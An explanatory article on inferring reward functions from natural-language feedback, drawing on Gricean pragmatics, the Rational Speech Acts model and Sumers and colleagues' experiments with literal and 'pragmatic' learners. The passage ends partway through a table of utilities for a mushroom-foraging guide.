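# Learning rewards from natural-language feedback read as pragmatic communication

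## Reward functions, utterances and how listeners infer meaning

Learning rewards from natural-language feedback means working out what a person wants from what they say about a machine's behaviour. It is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the learner) acts, receives numerical rewards and tries to get more of them. It also draws on pragmatics, the study of how speakers convey more than their words literally mean. Researchers who combine the two treat a remark such as "good job" as something a person chose to say in a particular situation because of what that person wants. They then build learners that infer what the person wants from the remark.

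*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a household robot to show how varied ordinary teaching is. The robot can recharge in the living room or the kitchen. Its owner prefers the living room, but nobody has programmed that preference in. If she finds the robot charging in the living room, she may say "Great job." If she finds it in the kitchen, she may say "You should have gone to the living room" or, more generally, "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen."

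"Great job" is evaluative feedback, a judgement on what the robot did. The robot can conclude that something about that charging session pleased its owner, but not whether it was the room, the hour, or the fact that it kept out of her way. "You should have gone to the living room" is imperative feedback, which names the better action. The robot learns what to do the next time the same situation comes up, but not what to do when a guest is asleep in the living room. "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen" is descriptive feedback. It concerns a feature of the situation, so it bears on anything the robot might do in a kitchen, including charging. Sumers and colleagues take it as evidence of negative reward when robot and person are both in the kitchen, which leaves open whether the owner minds the robot being there alone.

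One owner with a single stable preference could make all three remarks. To infer that preference, a learner needs a formal way to represent it.

### Rewards, features and weights

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states (for example, the robot is in the hall with a low battery), a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function that assigns a number to each action in each state, and a number of steps. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the highest expected total reward. Planning works backwards from the last step. The value of a state with five steps left is the highest sum any action gives of the immediate reward and the expected value of the next state with four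 steps left. Many versions have no fixed end and use a discount factor, a number below one that shrinks later rewards more.

Planning makes preferences harder to infer. A robot may cross a room its owner dislikes because the only outlet lies beyond it. To study preferences alone, researchers therefore often use the contextual bandit, a Markov decision process with a single step. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with mushroom foraging. The forager comes to a patch with a few mushrooms, picks one, receives its reward, and moves on to a new patch that does not depend on the last choice.

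In both settings these authors assume that the reward is linear in features:

R(s, a) = w · φ(s, a)

Here φ(s, a) is a list of ones and zeros showing which features action a has in state s, and w is a list of weights showing how much the person likes or dislikes each feature. The dot means multiplying each feature's value by its weight and adding the results.

Suppose the robot tracks two features, "in the kitchen" and "in the same room as the owner". An owner with weights (−2, 0) dislikes having the robot in the kitchen and is indifferent to its company. An owner with weights (0, −2) dislikes its company and is indifferent to whether it is in the kitchen. While the owner is cooking, charging in the kitchen scores −2 and charging in the living room scores 0 under both sets of weights. Once she moves to the living room after dinner, the living room still scores higher under the first set,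 but the kitchen scores higher under the second.

The learner has to infer w because the owner never displays her weights and would struggle to write them down, and a list of approved actions would not cover new circumstances. Learning weights also requires less evidence, since ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 combinations but need only ten weights. However, a linear reward misses interactions between features. For example, an owner may object to the robot being in the kitchen only when she is there to see it. The learner can represent that preference only if somebody has given it a third feature for the robot and the owner being in the kitchen together.

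### What behaviour leaves open

People's behaviour is one source of evidence about w. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that observed behaviour is roughly optimal for some reward function and looks for that function. Ng and Russell (2000) identified the main obstacle in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. If the owner carries the robot to the living room every evening while she cooks, both of the weight vectors above explain her behaviour.

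*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) traces the ambiguity to three causes. First, any behaviour is optimal for a person whose reward is constant, so observing her can never rule out a constant reward. Second, adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change what a person does. For example, rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four states express the same preference in different units. These two causes shouldn't trouble a robot builder much. Third, two different preferences can agree in the situation observed, as in the kitchen example. Amin and Singh show that observing more situations can remove this third ambiguity, and that a learner free to rearrange how actions lead to states needs a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically.

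A robot in somebody's home has no such freedom, and in one fixed environment even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021). *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that, for agents whose choices keep some randomness, behaviour determines the reward only up to a "potential". A potential assigns a number to every state, and the reward for each step changes by the discounted number of the state the agent enters minus the number of the state it leaves. Along any route these changes cancel except at the two ends, so they give the agent no reason to choose differently.

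Speech can avoid part of this problem, because the owner can mention the kitchen without waiting for an evening when the two hypotheses make different predictions.

### Feedback as quantity and feedback as evidence

A learner can use what the owner says in two ways. It can convert each remark into a scalar reward, say +1 for "Great job" and −1 for each of the two complaints, and look for behaviour that earns the highest total. The two complaints then become the same signal although their content differs. Or it can treat each remark as evidence about w and compare how probable those words would be from owners with different weights. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, illustrate the contrast with a two-year-old who gets candy for using the toilet. He might conclude that the toilet is a good way to get candy,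 or that using it must be the right thing to do because his parents rewarded it. Across three sets of experiments, Ho and colleagues found that people who teach with rewards and punishments strongly tend to use them in the second way, as communication.

If teachers do mean their feedback as communication, the learner needs Bayes' rule:

P(w | u) ∝ P(u | w) · P(w)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the learner computes the right-hand side for every candidate w, then rescales the results to sum to one. P(w) is what the learner believed before the utterance u. The difficult term is P(u | w), the probability that a person with weights w would choose these words. It depends on how people talk, which philosophers of language had studied for decades before the question came up in robotics.

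### Grice's maxims

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, asked how hearers work out what a speaker meant from what the speaker said. In one of his examples, somebody asks how a mutual friend is doing in his new job at a bank and hears that the friend likes his colleagues and "hasn't been to prison yet". The speaker may be implying, without saying it, that the friend is the sort to give in to temptation. Grice coined the term "implicature" for what a speaker implies in this way.

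Grice argued that hearers can work out implicatures because they presume that the speaker is cooperating. He spelled out this presumption in maxims, two of which matter most for feedback. Under the maxim of quantity, speakers should be as informative as the purpose requires, and no more. The maxim of relation is "Be relevant." Both have counterparts outside conversation. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to pass four, not two or six. Someone mixing a cake does not expect to be handed an oven cloth, even though it will be useful later.

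By the maxim of relation, an owner who mentions the kitchen to a robot that has just charged there is presumably commenting on that. By the maxim of quantity, an owner who disliked having the robot around in any room could have said "I don't like seeing you", which is shorter and rules out more. She added "in the kitchen", so other rooms are probably fine. This inference, which a literal reading would not produce, favours the weights (−2, 0) over (0, −2).

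Grice wrote the maxims as if the purpose of talk were to exchange information as effectively as possible. He called this too narrow and said the scheme should extend to influencing or directing what others do. Teaching a robot is an example of this broader use.

### The Rational Speech Acts model

The Rational Speech Acts model expresses this reasoning mathematically. *Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (2026) calls it the most prominent formal account in probabilistic pragmatics. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, credit the basic version to Frank and Goodman (2012). The model has three layers. Let w now stand for whatever the listener wants to know, such as a fact about the world or a person's weights.

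Literal listener: L₀(w | u) ∝ True(u, w) · P(w)

Speaker: S₁(u | w) ∝ exp(α · [ln L₀(w | u) − C(u)])

Pragmatic listener: L₁(w | u) ∝ S₁(u | w) · P(w)

The literal listener discards every w for which the utterance is false (True is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false) and otherwise keeps its prior beliefs. The speaker knows w and prefers utterances that lead the literal listener to assign w a high probability, with a penalty C(u) for long or awkward phrases. The parameter α sets how reliably the speaker picks the best utterance. The pragmatic listener uses Bayes' rule to infer w from the speaker's choice of u.

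Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues use a textbook example in which Alice says, "I ate some of the cookies." Most people take her to mean that she left a few, although the sentence is also true if she ate them all. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, "some but not all" and "all". Alice can say only "some" or "all", both words have zero utterance cost, and α = 1.

"Some" is true whether Alice left some cookies or ate them all, so the literal listener who hears it stays at 0.5 for each world. "All" is true only if she ate them all, so the literal listener gives that world probability 1. If Alice left some cookies, "all" is false and the speaker says "some" with probability 1. If she ate them all, both words are true, but "all" scores 1 and "some" scores 0.5, so after rescaling the speaker says "all" with probability 2/3 and "some" with probability 1/3. The pragmatic listener who hears "some"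 multiplies the speaker's probability of saying it in each world by the prior of 0.5. This gives 1 × 0.5 and 1/3 × 0.5, which rescale to a 0.75 probability that Alice left some cookies and 0.25 that she ate them all.

| On the word "some" | Some but not all | All |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener's belief | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Speaker's chance of saying it in that world | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Pragmatic listener's belief | 0.75 | 0.25 |

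The inference depends on the speaker's reliability, the listener's prior beliefs and, most of all, the available utterances. Making the speaker more reliable by setting α = 2 raises the pragmatic listener's probability that Alice did not eat everything from 0.75 to 0.83. As α approaches zero, it falls only to 0.67, because even a speaker who picks at random among true statements would sometimes have said "all" if Alice had eaten everything. Prior beliefs can outweigh the inference. If the pragmatic listener starts out 80% sure that Alice ate everything, and the literal listener inside the speaker model stays neutral, "some" lowers that to 57%, which is still more likely than not. With the original prior, letting Alice also say "some but not all" at no extra cost returns the probability that she did not eat everything to 0.5, because she then has a more precise option in either world. Giving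 the longer phrase a cost of 1 raises it to about 0.63.

Scontras and colleagues show that the speaker equation factors into truth, informativeness and economy, which correspond to Grice's maxims of quality, quantity and manner. The basic model leaves out his maxim of relation, so a modeller who wants relevance has to build it into the speaker's goals. *Conversational Implicatures* (2025) raises the deeper objection that Grice's account has no obvious place for a literal listener, and that a speaker who plans for one is naive because real hearers look past literal meaning. This criticism seems fair for conversation between people, but it has less force when the hearer is a machine, because people may well expect a robot to take them literally and choose their words accordingly.

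### Any act as a choice that reveals reward

The same inversion works with evidence other than words. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, generalize it to almost anything a person does around a robot. Their method needs the set of options the person chose from and a grounding function ψ that maps each option to robot behaviour. It assumes the person picks option c with probability proportional to exp(β · r(ψ(c))), where r is the reward function and β corresponds to α. When somebody switches a robot off, the options are "off" and "do nothing". The first grounds to the robot halting where it stands and the second to whatever it was about to do, so the robot learns that halting was probably better. The same method covers demonstrations, comparisons, physical shoves and reward functions written by a designer, the last of which is known as inverse reward design.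 Jeon and colleagues call their version for language equivalent to the Rational Speech Acts model. The structure is the same, but their speaker scores an utterance by the reward of the behaviour it permits, while the speaker in the basic model scores it by how well it informs the listener. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) casts six kinds of feedback in this form, including descriptive feedback, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) also builds on the framework. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the exponential choice rule as the standard model of human decision-making, but objects to the habit of fixing one β for all of a person's feedback, as if every judgement were equally reliable. Jeon and colleagues point out a different weakness, which is that the robot usually cannot observe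 the options a person had in mind and has to guess them. As Alice's third phrase showed, a wrong guess about what somebody could have said is enough to create or erase an implicature.

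## Turning praise, corrections and descriptions into evidence about features

A learner that works backwards from a speaker's choice of words has to guess what else the speaker could have said. Sumers and colleagues mostly avoid that guess when learning feature weights from ordinary remarks. Their learner identifies how positive each remark is and which features it concerns, a task known as aspect-based sentiment analysis. It then looks for weights that would account for the tone.

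### From a message to an equation

After the learner acts, the teacher writes a message, which the program processes in stages. It first splits the text at full stops, commas, semicolons and exclamation marks, so that "pink is good, but go for the squares next time!" becomes two utterances. A classifier then labels each utterance as evaluative, imperative or descriptive feedback. To train it, Sumers and colleagues labelled 685 utterances from pilot games. The classifier uses only single words and pairs of neighbouring words, and it reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) of 0.86.

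Next, the program scores the tone using VADER, a word list and set of rules that Hutto and Gilbert published in 2014 for social media posts. VADER returns a value between −1 and 1, which the program multiplies by 30 to get the sentiment, ζ (zeta).

The remaining ingredient is f, a list that shows how much the utterance concerns each feature. Its calculation depends on the form of the feedback:

- For evaluative feedback, f counts the features of the learner's last trajectory, meaning the sequence of things it just did.
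- For imperative feedback, the program works out which actions the teacher named and counts the features of those.
- For descriptive feedback, f marks the features that the words mention, whatever the learner did.

The program then divides f by its total so that the entries add up to one. Without this step, praise for collecting five objects would count for more than a comment about one object.

The examples below come from a game in which a robot collects coloured shapes.

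| Utterance | Form | What f contains | ζ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep it up excellent" | Evaluative | Features of the objects the robot just collected | +17 |
| "Not a good move" | Evaluative | Features of the objects the robot just collected | −10 |
| "Top left would have been better" | Imperative | Features of the objects in the top left corner | +17 |
| "The light-blue squares are high valued" | Descriptive | Blue square | +13 |
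| "I think Yellow is bad" | Descriptive | Yellow | −16 |

The last stage is Bayesian linear regression, which assumes that

ζ ~ N(f · w, σ²)

In words, the sentiment equals the average weight of the features under discussion, plus noise with variance σ². A teacher who loves blue squares should sound pleased when she talks about them. This equation takes the place of P(u | w) in Bayes' rule, but it gives only the probability of a sentiment once the topic is fixed. It doesn't include the probability that she brings up blue squares at all, so the learner infers nothing from her choice of topic.

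Before the first message, every weight has a mean of 0 and a variance of 25 (a standard deviation of 5), so about 95% of the probability lies between −10 and 10, the range of object values in the practice levels. The noise variance is 1/2. Sumers and colleagues chose this value and the multiplier of 30 by grid search, trying many settings and keeping the one that worked best.

With normal distributions on both sides, the update has an exact formula. Let μ be the list of current estimates and Σ the table of their variances and covariances. Then

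μ_new = μ + Σf · (ζ − f · μ) / (f · Σf + σ²)

Σ_new = Σ − (Σf)(Σf)ᵀ / (f · Σf + σ²)

The term ζ − f · μ is the difference between the observed tone and the expected tone. Each weight changes in proportion to that difference and to how much its uncertainty contributes to the uncertainty about f · w.

### Which feature earned the praise

Suppose the robot collects one blue square and one yellow circle, and the teacher writes "Keep it up excellent". If we ignore all other features, f is (½, ½) and ζ is 17. The variance of f · w is ¼ × 25 + ¼ × 25 = 12.5, and adding the noise variance of 0.5 gives 13. Each weight has a covariance of ½ × 25 = 12.5 with f · w, so each estimate rises from 0 to 17 × 12.5/13, or about 16.3.

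The learner is now confident about the average of the two weights, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, but the standard deviation for either weight alone is still 3.6. If blue squares are worth less than 16.3, yellow circles must be worth more. The variance of the difference between the weights was 50 before the praise and is still 50, so the learner has found out nothing about which object the teacher liked. A hundred more compliments on the same pair of objects would leave that variance at 50. This is the credit-assignment problem of working out which part of a behaviour deserves credit for a good result. It has the same source as the ambiguity in the kitchen example.

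The split depends on the mix of objects. For three blue squares and one yellow circle, the same praise raises the blue square to 19.8 and the yellow circle to 6.6, because the more common feature gets more of the credit. Praise and criticism of many varied trajectories can therefore eventually distinguish the features' weights.

A description works faster. If the teacher follows the praise for one object of each kind with "The light-blue squares are high valued", with f = (1, 0) and ζ = 13, the standard deviations fall to 0.7 for the blue square and 1.5 for the yellow circle, so one sentence mostly separates the two weights. But the estimates are now 13.1 for the blue square and 19.3 for the yellow circle. The praise is evidence that the two average about 17, and the description is evidence that the blue square is worth about 13, so the yellow circle's estimate comes out higher. A human listener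 would take the description as an explanation of the praise and conclude that the blue square is the better one.

The problem is that the learner treats tone as a measurement. It compares +13 with +17 as if the teacher had measured both on the same scale, but the difference only reflects how VADER scores "high valued" and "excellent". If the description had scored +20, the estimates would have been almost exactly reversed, at 19.9 and 13.1. (It doesn't matter that these estimates exceed 10, because the scale of the weights is arbitrary.) Language seems better suited to conveying which features matter than how much they matter. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) therefore uses spoken corrections to specify the relevant features and demonstrations to set their weights.

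The same credit-assignment problem arises when robots learn from feedback without language. When somebody pushes a robot onto a different path, that single correction changes many features at once. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) instead lets the person move an object while the robot's motion stays fixed, so the moved object is the only explanation for the correction. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) has people add a reason in their own words when they choose between two behaviours, so that the reward model relies less on features that just happened to accompany the preferred one.

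### What teachers wrote

Sumers and colleagues studied how people teach when nobody tells them what kind of feedback to give. They recruited 104 pairs of teachers and learners through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a level and collect objects. Each level had 20 objects, five in each corner, each worth between −10 and 10 points. The learner saw only the objects' colours and shapes, while the teacher also saw their values. The teacher watched the robot and then had unlimited time to write feedback.

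An object's colour determined the sign of its value, and its shape determined the magnitude. In one version, pink squares were worth 8 to 10 points and pink triangles 1 to 3. Shuffling the colours and shapes gave 36 versions, each representing a person with different tastes. The learner could reach only one corner in eight seconds, so it in effect chose one of 124 sets of objects (four corners, each with 31 ways to take at least one of five objects).

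Each pair played ten episodes, for 1,040 in all. Evaluative feedback appeared in 63% of episodes, descriptive feedback in 34% and imperative feedback in 6%. These percentages add up to more than 100% because teachers could write several messages, and they are approximate because they come from the classifier. Sumers and colleagues say imperatives were rare because, in this task, it is harder to specify the best set of objects than to describe what good objects look like. Teachers might well use more imperatives if they only had to say "living room".

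As the game went on and the learner's score improved, teachers also moved from describing the objects to giving praise, a pattern that education researchers call scaffolding. The trend briefly reversed when learners did badly on the sixth level. Teaching in this order partly makes sense because, in the regression, a description can raise the weight of an object that the robot has never touched, whereas praise applies only to what the robot has already collected.

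Some pairs did poorly. Some learners ignored their teachers, who became frustrated, and some teachers misunderstood the task or wrote irrelevant messages. Sumers and colleagues kept these pairs in the data, which makes the corpus messier than most and probably closer to what a household robot would hear.

### A literal learner, two extra rules and a network

They then built three artificial learners. The literal learner applies only the procedure above, and it handles neutral remarks badly. Teachers often wrote just "top left" or "pink circles" to mean that these were good. VADER finds no sentiment in such a phrase, so ζ is 0, which counts in the regression as strong evidence that pink circles are worth nothing. If the teacher later writes a description of pink circles that scores +17, their estimated value reaches only 8.4. Without the first message, it would have reached 16.7.

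The second learner, called "pragmatic", adds two rules inspired by Grice's maxims. The first follows the maxim of quantity. It counts a neutral mention as positive, with ζ = 15, on the idea that teachers leave out what is obvious. The second follows the maxim of relation. If teachers talk about what matters, the features they leave out are probably not useful, so after every update the learner makes another with ζ = −30 for all features that the first did not involve.

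The second rule has a large effect. There are nine combinations of colour and shape, so a message about blue squares leaves out eight. If the extra update spreads f evenly over those eight, the estimate for each falls from 0 to about −26. Later messages can reverse this drop. For example, a message that describes pink squares at +13 raises the estimate for pink squares to about +12. The extra update after that message lowers the estimate for blue squares only from 12.7 to 12.4, because that estimate already has little uncertainty.

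Neither rule involves inference about a speaker. The learner does not consider what a teacher with other weights would have written and has no list of alternative utterances, so it does not fit the definition of a pragmatic listener. Sumers and colleagues describe the rules as a simpler heuristic that replaces recursive reasoning. They also set the −30 by grid search.

The third learner is a small neural network that predicts all nine weights from a message and the features of the trajectory it refers to, with no built-in knowledge of the forms of feedback. Sumers and colleagues balanced the number of games with positive and negative scores, which left 388 episodes from 98 teachers. They rewrote each episode for all 36 versions of the game by swapping the colours and shapes in both the message and the trajectory, producing nearly 14,000 training examples. They tested the network only on teachers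 and reward functions absent from its training data.

The network learned to treat the forms differently. It applied praise and criticism to the features of the trajectory, and it linked words such as "pink" directly to the matching weights. But it failed on negative descriptions, where a teacher says that a feature is bad. In the preprint, Sumers and colleagues attribute this failure to the network averaging the words of a message, which loses their order. In the published version, they point to how rarely teachers wrote such messages and suggest more data. Both explanations could be true. In either case, being unable to learn from "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen" is a serious limitation for a robot.

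### The live test

For the main test, 148 new people recruited through the research platform Prolific each taught one of the three learners for ten levels. Sumers and colleagues also replayed the messages from the human pairs to the same learners. A learner scores 100 if it collects the best possible set of objects on every level.

| Learner | Replayed messages | Live teachers | Number of live games |
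|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 30.6 | 34.7 | 46 |
| Network | 25.3 | 35.0 | 55 |
| "Pragmatic" | 38.2 | 42.8 | 47 |
| Human | – | 44.3 | 104 |

Sumers and colleagues estimate that the two extra rules add 7.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 12.9. The estimate pools live games, where the gain was 8.1 points, and replayed games, where it was 7.6. The live result is more convincing because the rules had to work with teachers who hadn't contributed to the original corpus. The interval for the network compared with the literal learner runs from 11.8 points worse to 4.3 points better, so the experiment doesn't settle which is better.

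All three learners scored higher with live teachers than in replay, and the network gained nearly ten points. In replay it did very badly with a few teachers who used unusual language, and the preprint suggests that live teachers noticed what the network was misinterpreting and adjusted their wording. The published analysis, however, finds no significant overall advantage for live teaching (p = 0.94), only one that grows over the ten episodes (p = 0.02). One would expect this growth if the benefit comes from teachers responding to what their particular learner does.

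The 1.5-point gap between the "pragmatic" learner and human learners is weak evidence about whether the program understands feedback as well as a person does, because some differences in their conditions helped the humans and others helped the programs. Human learners saw their score and running bonus after every level, which gave them information about the values that no artificial learner had. But they had to steer a robot against the clock, and some of them ignored their teachers, while the programs only had to select the best set of objects according to their current estimates. The programs were also given a list of the relevant colours and shapes and their synonyms. In addition, the two groups of human participants were recruited on different platforms.

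The extra rules may also help for a reason unrelated to implicature. Before each level, the learner draws a random set of weights from its current beliefs and acts as if they were true. An unmentioned object has a mean weight of 0, so about half the time the literal learner draws a positive weight for it and goes to collect it. The push to −26 prevents this. In a ten-level game with many negative-value objects, caution about unknown objects may be worth several points whatever the teacher meant by her silence. A fairer comparison would use a literal learner whose starting mean was negative for every object. The test also added both rules at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the 7.8 points.

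### Results for each form of feedback

A further test fed the learners messages drawn at random from the whole human corpus, each with the trajectory it referred to, and measured their scores on 100 new levels after every message. The published paper gives these averages over ten messages:

| Learner | All messages | Evaluative only | Descriptive only | Imperative only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 40.5 | 38.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 |
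| Network | 47.6 | 54.3 | 53.2 | – |
| "Pragmatic" | 52.5 | 50.4 | 58.2 | 31.7 |

The extra rules add 17.6 points for descriptive feedback, 15.0 for imperative feedback and 11.7 for evaluative feedback. Descriptions gain the most, perhaps because they leave the most for the listener to infer. A listener who hears "pink circles" has to supply the judgement and guess about everything else, whereas "excellent" already contains the judgement.

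Imperative feedback is the least informative. In this game it always named a corner, and the program then spread the credit over all five objects there, including any that the teacher would have avoided. The network has no score for imperative feedback because its input did not include what lay in each corner, so it could not link "top left" to particular objects.

The network beats both hand-built learners on evaluative feedback, even though the regression seems most natural there. It also beats the literal learner on the full corpus, after only tying with it in live play. Sumers and colleagues think this is because the network does poorly with a single teacher's habits and benefits from a mix of messages from many teachers. The live result matters more for a household robot, since it will mostly hear from the same few people.

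These results do show an advantage over a plain scalar reward. When the learner attaches a score of +17 to features rather than to one level's set of objects, the score carries over to the next level, where the objects are different. But the learner still reduces the teacher's words to one number and a list of topics, and it loses any meaning that fits neither.

### What silence about a feature means

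The rule about unmentioned features reasonably assumes that teachers talk about what matters, but it treats unmentioned features as bad rather than unimportant. Applied exactly as published, it also goes wrong when the teacher is complaining. After "I think Yellow is bad", at −16, the three yellow combinations fall to about −15 and the extra update lowers the other six to about −27, so the learner now rates yellow above the other colours. By the same logic, a robot that hears "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen" would lower its rating of the living room even more than its rating of the kitchen, although the remark naturally implies that other rooms are fine. This flaw rarely showed up in the game because teachers rarely described features as bad.

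Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, tested the other conclusion, that an unmentioned feature is irrelevant. They asked people which of two mushrooms they preferred and which features had decided their choice. Suppose someone prefers a mushroom with features (0, 1) to one with features (10, 2) and mentions only the first feature. The researchers assume that this person would also prefer (0, 2) to (10, 1), and add this swapped comparison to the training data. When there are six features, an answer that mentions one yields up to 31 extra comparisons, and an answer that mentions all six yields none.

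In simulations, this method combined with questions about individual features learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than a method that asked only which mushroom was better. The advantage was largest when few features mattered, as the number of extra comparisons would suggest. It persisted when Peng and colleagues used real people's descriptions of flights, which GPT-4 converted into lists of relevant features. In a study with 36 people, twelve for each type of question, those who described what mattered took no longer and reported no more difficulty than those who only chose a mushroom. Because the groups were so small, this rules out only a fairly large extra burden. The method assumes that an unmentioned feature was irrelevant to that comparison, not that the person never cares about it.

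A third interpretation of silence is that the speaker accepts whatever they don't mention. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses this interpretation in a system that learns from spoken remarks together with physical corrections, such as a driver's tug on the steering wheel. A driver who says "slow down near schools" implicitly accepts the car's current lane and route. A language model, which replaces the sentiment tool and hand-written patterns of 2020, marks which features the remark concerns. The system gives those features a wide prior variance and all others a very narrow one, so the unmentioned weights stay close to their current values. This also helps with credit assignment. A swerve away from traffic cones may bring the car nearer to a puddle, but if the driver says "Stay away from cones", the system changes its estimate for the cones and changes its estimate for the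 puddle very little.

The system also replaces the fixed noise variance of 1/2 with the language model's stated confidence about each feature, so a vague "Stay away!" moves the weights less than a remark that names the cones. In simulated driving and robot manipulation, Abi Nader and colleagues report over 70% less error in the learned rewards than with physical corrections alone or with simpler ways of combining the two signals. The system changes several things at once, so that figure doesn't isolate the effect of how it treats silence.

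The right interpretation depends on the situation. An owner's silence about the living room means something different when she has just complained about the kitchen than when she is listing everything she likes. A fixed rule cannot make that distinction, and Sumers and colleagues suggested improving their learner by having it reason about the teacher's mind. To do so, the learner needs a probability for each remark the teacher might have made. Abi Nader and colleagues consider this infeasible for free-form speech and have the language model estimate the intended change in weights directly. Calculating the probabilities becomes feasible when the speaker has only a limited set of instructions and descriptions to choose from.

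## How a helpful speaker chooses between instructing and describing

In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers and colleagues model the speaker as a guide advising a mushroom forager. The guide can say one of 39 things, few enough to give each one a probability. Nine are instructions that each name a mushroom to take, and 30 are descriptions that each state what one feature is worth. The guide knows the true values and tends to pick the utterance that will earn the forager the most.

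Each mushroom is green, red or blue, and spotted, solid or striped, which makes nine kinds. Green is worth +2, red 0 and blue −2. Spotted is worth +1, solid 0 and striped −1. A mushroom's reward is the sum of its two feature values, so a spotted green mushroom is worth the most, at +3, and a striped blue one the least, at −3. Each patch holds mushrooms of three different kinds, so there are 84 possible patches.

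### What an utterance does to a literal listener

An instruction resembles the imperative feedback of the object-collecting game, except that it names an action to take now. In the model, an instruction is a partial policy, which specifies what to do in only some situations. A literal listener who hears "Take the spotted red mushroom" takes that mushroom wherever it grows and picks at random in any patch without it. The listener doesn't consider why the guide recommended that mushroom, so the instruction gives the listener no reason to prefer other spotted mushrooms.

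A description pairs one feature with one of five values from −2 to +2. The listener starts by treating all 15,625 combinations of values for the six features as equally likely. "Blue is worth −2" rules out all but the 3,125 in which blue has that value. The listener then averages each mushroom's reward over the remaining combinations and picks a mushroom with probability proportional to exp(3 · average reward). Features the guide didn't mention average to zero. So in a patch of three mushrooms, one of them blue, the listener avoids the blue one about 99.9% of the time and chooses evenly between the other two.

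### Maximizing reward instead of informing

The speaker in the basic Rational Speech Acts model would make a poor guide. It tries to give the listener accurate beliefs, and all six true descriptions do that equally well, because each gives the value of one feature and leaves five unknown. "Red is worth 0" is as informative as "Green is worth +2", but a forager who hears it still has to pick at random.

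In *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021) simulated both kinds of speaker in a world with the same structure, using shapes in place of spots and stripes. The informing speaker chose at random among the true descriptions, and its listener earned 0.54 per choice on average. A speaker who always chose the description that would earn the listener the most from the objects in view, true or not, raised the average to 1.67. The difference comes from relevance, the maxim that the basic model leaves out. For a friend about to step into a busy street, a remark about a passing cloud may remove as much uncertainty as one about an oncoming car, but only the remark about the car will help the friend cross.

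Sumers and colleagues also considered a speaker who picks the best action in advance and tries only to make the listener take it. Such a speaker might tell the friend at the kerb, "Cross after that car passes!" A speaker who considers the result of each action the listener might take could say "Look both ways!", which also works at the next street. In a simulation, both speakers planned for all nine objects at once and always chose a highest-scoring message. With the speaker who focused on the single best object, the listener's average reward was 0.96 per choice in patches of three objects. With the speaker who considered all nine, it was 1.28, because that speaker's message was still useful when the best object was missing.

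Choosing words for their effect on what the listener does later is a form of reward design. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) defines the optimal reward function as the one that leads an agent to score highest on the designer's own measure of success, averaged over the environments the agent may face. In one simulation, an agent lives in a grid with food in one randomly chosen corner and water in another. The measure of success counts only the time the agent spends not hungry, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, so it penalized thirst even though thirst plays no direct part in the measure of success. Reward functions that made quenching thirst too attractive did worse, because the agent neglected food.

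So the most useful reward function to give an agent doesn't have to describe accurately what the designer cares about. The mushroom guide has the same problem but gives a sentence instead of a table of numbers. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) point out in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* that for a single known patch, the guide has the same objective as the reward designer. They credit this single-environment version partly to *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which had already compared a reward designer to the speaker in models of pragmatics.

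### The present patch and later ones

A guide may accompany the forager to only one patch, and the forager may then visit others alone. Sumers and colleagues define the horizon H as the number of mushrooms the forager will pick after hearing the utterance. The forager picks the first from the patch in view and the other H − 1 from patches the guide can't see, each equally likely to be any of the 84.

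The present utility of an utterance is the reward the listener can expect in the visible patch:

U_present(u) = Σ π(a | u) · R(a), summed over the three mushrooms a in the patch

Here π(a | u) is the probability that the listener picks mushroom a after hearing u, and R(a) is that mushroom's true reward. The future utility, U_future(u), is the same quantity averaged over all 84 patches. The speaker combines them as the expected reward per mushroom picked:

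U(u) = (1/H) · U_present(u) + (1 − 1/H) · U_future(u)

With H = 1, only the present patch counts. With H = 4, it makes up a quarter of the total, and its share approaches zero as H grows. Sumers and colleagues interpret H as the listener's degree of autonomy, from someone on a guided walk (H = 1) to a student who will forage alone for years (large H).

They follow one patch in which the spotted red mushroom is the best and none is green. Suppose the other two are a solid red mushroom and a solid blue one. An instruction and three true descriptions then have these utilities:

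| Utterance | Present utility (H = 1) | Future utility | H = 2 | H = 3 | H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red mushroom" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| "Spotted is worth +1" | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
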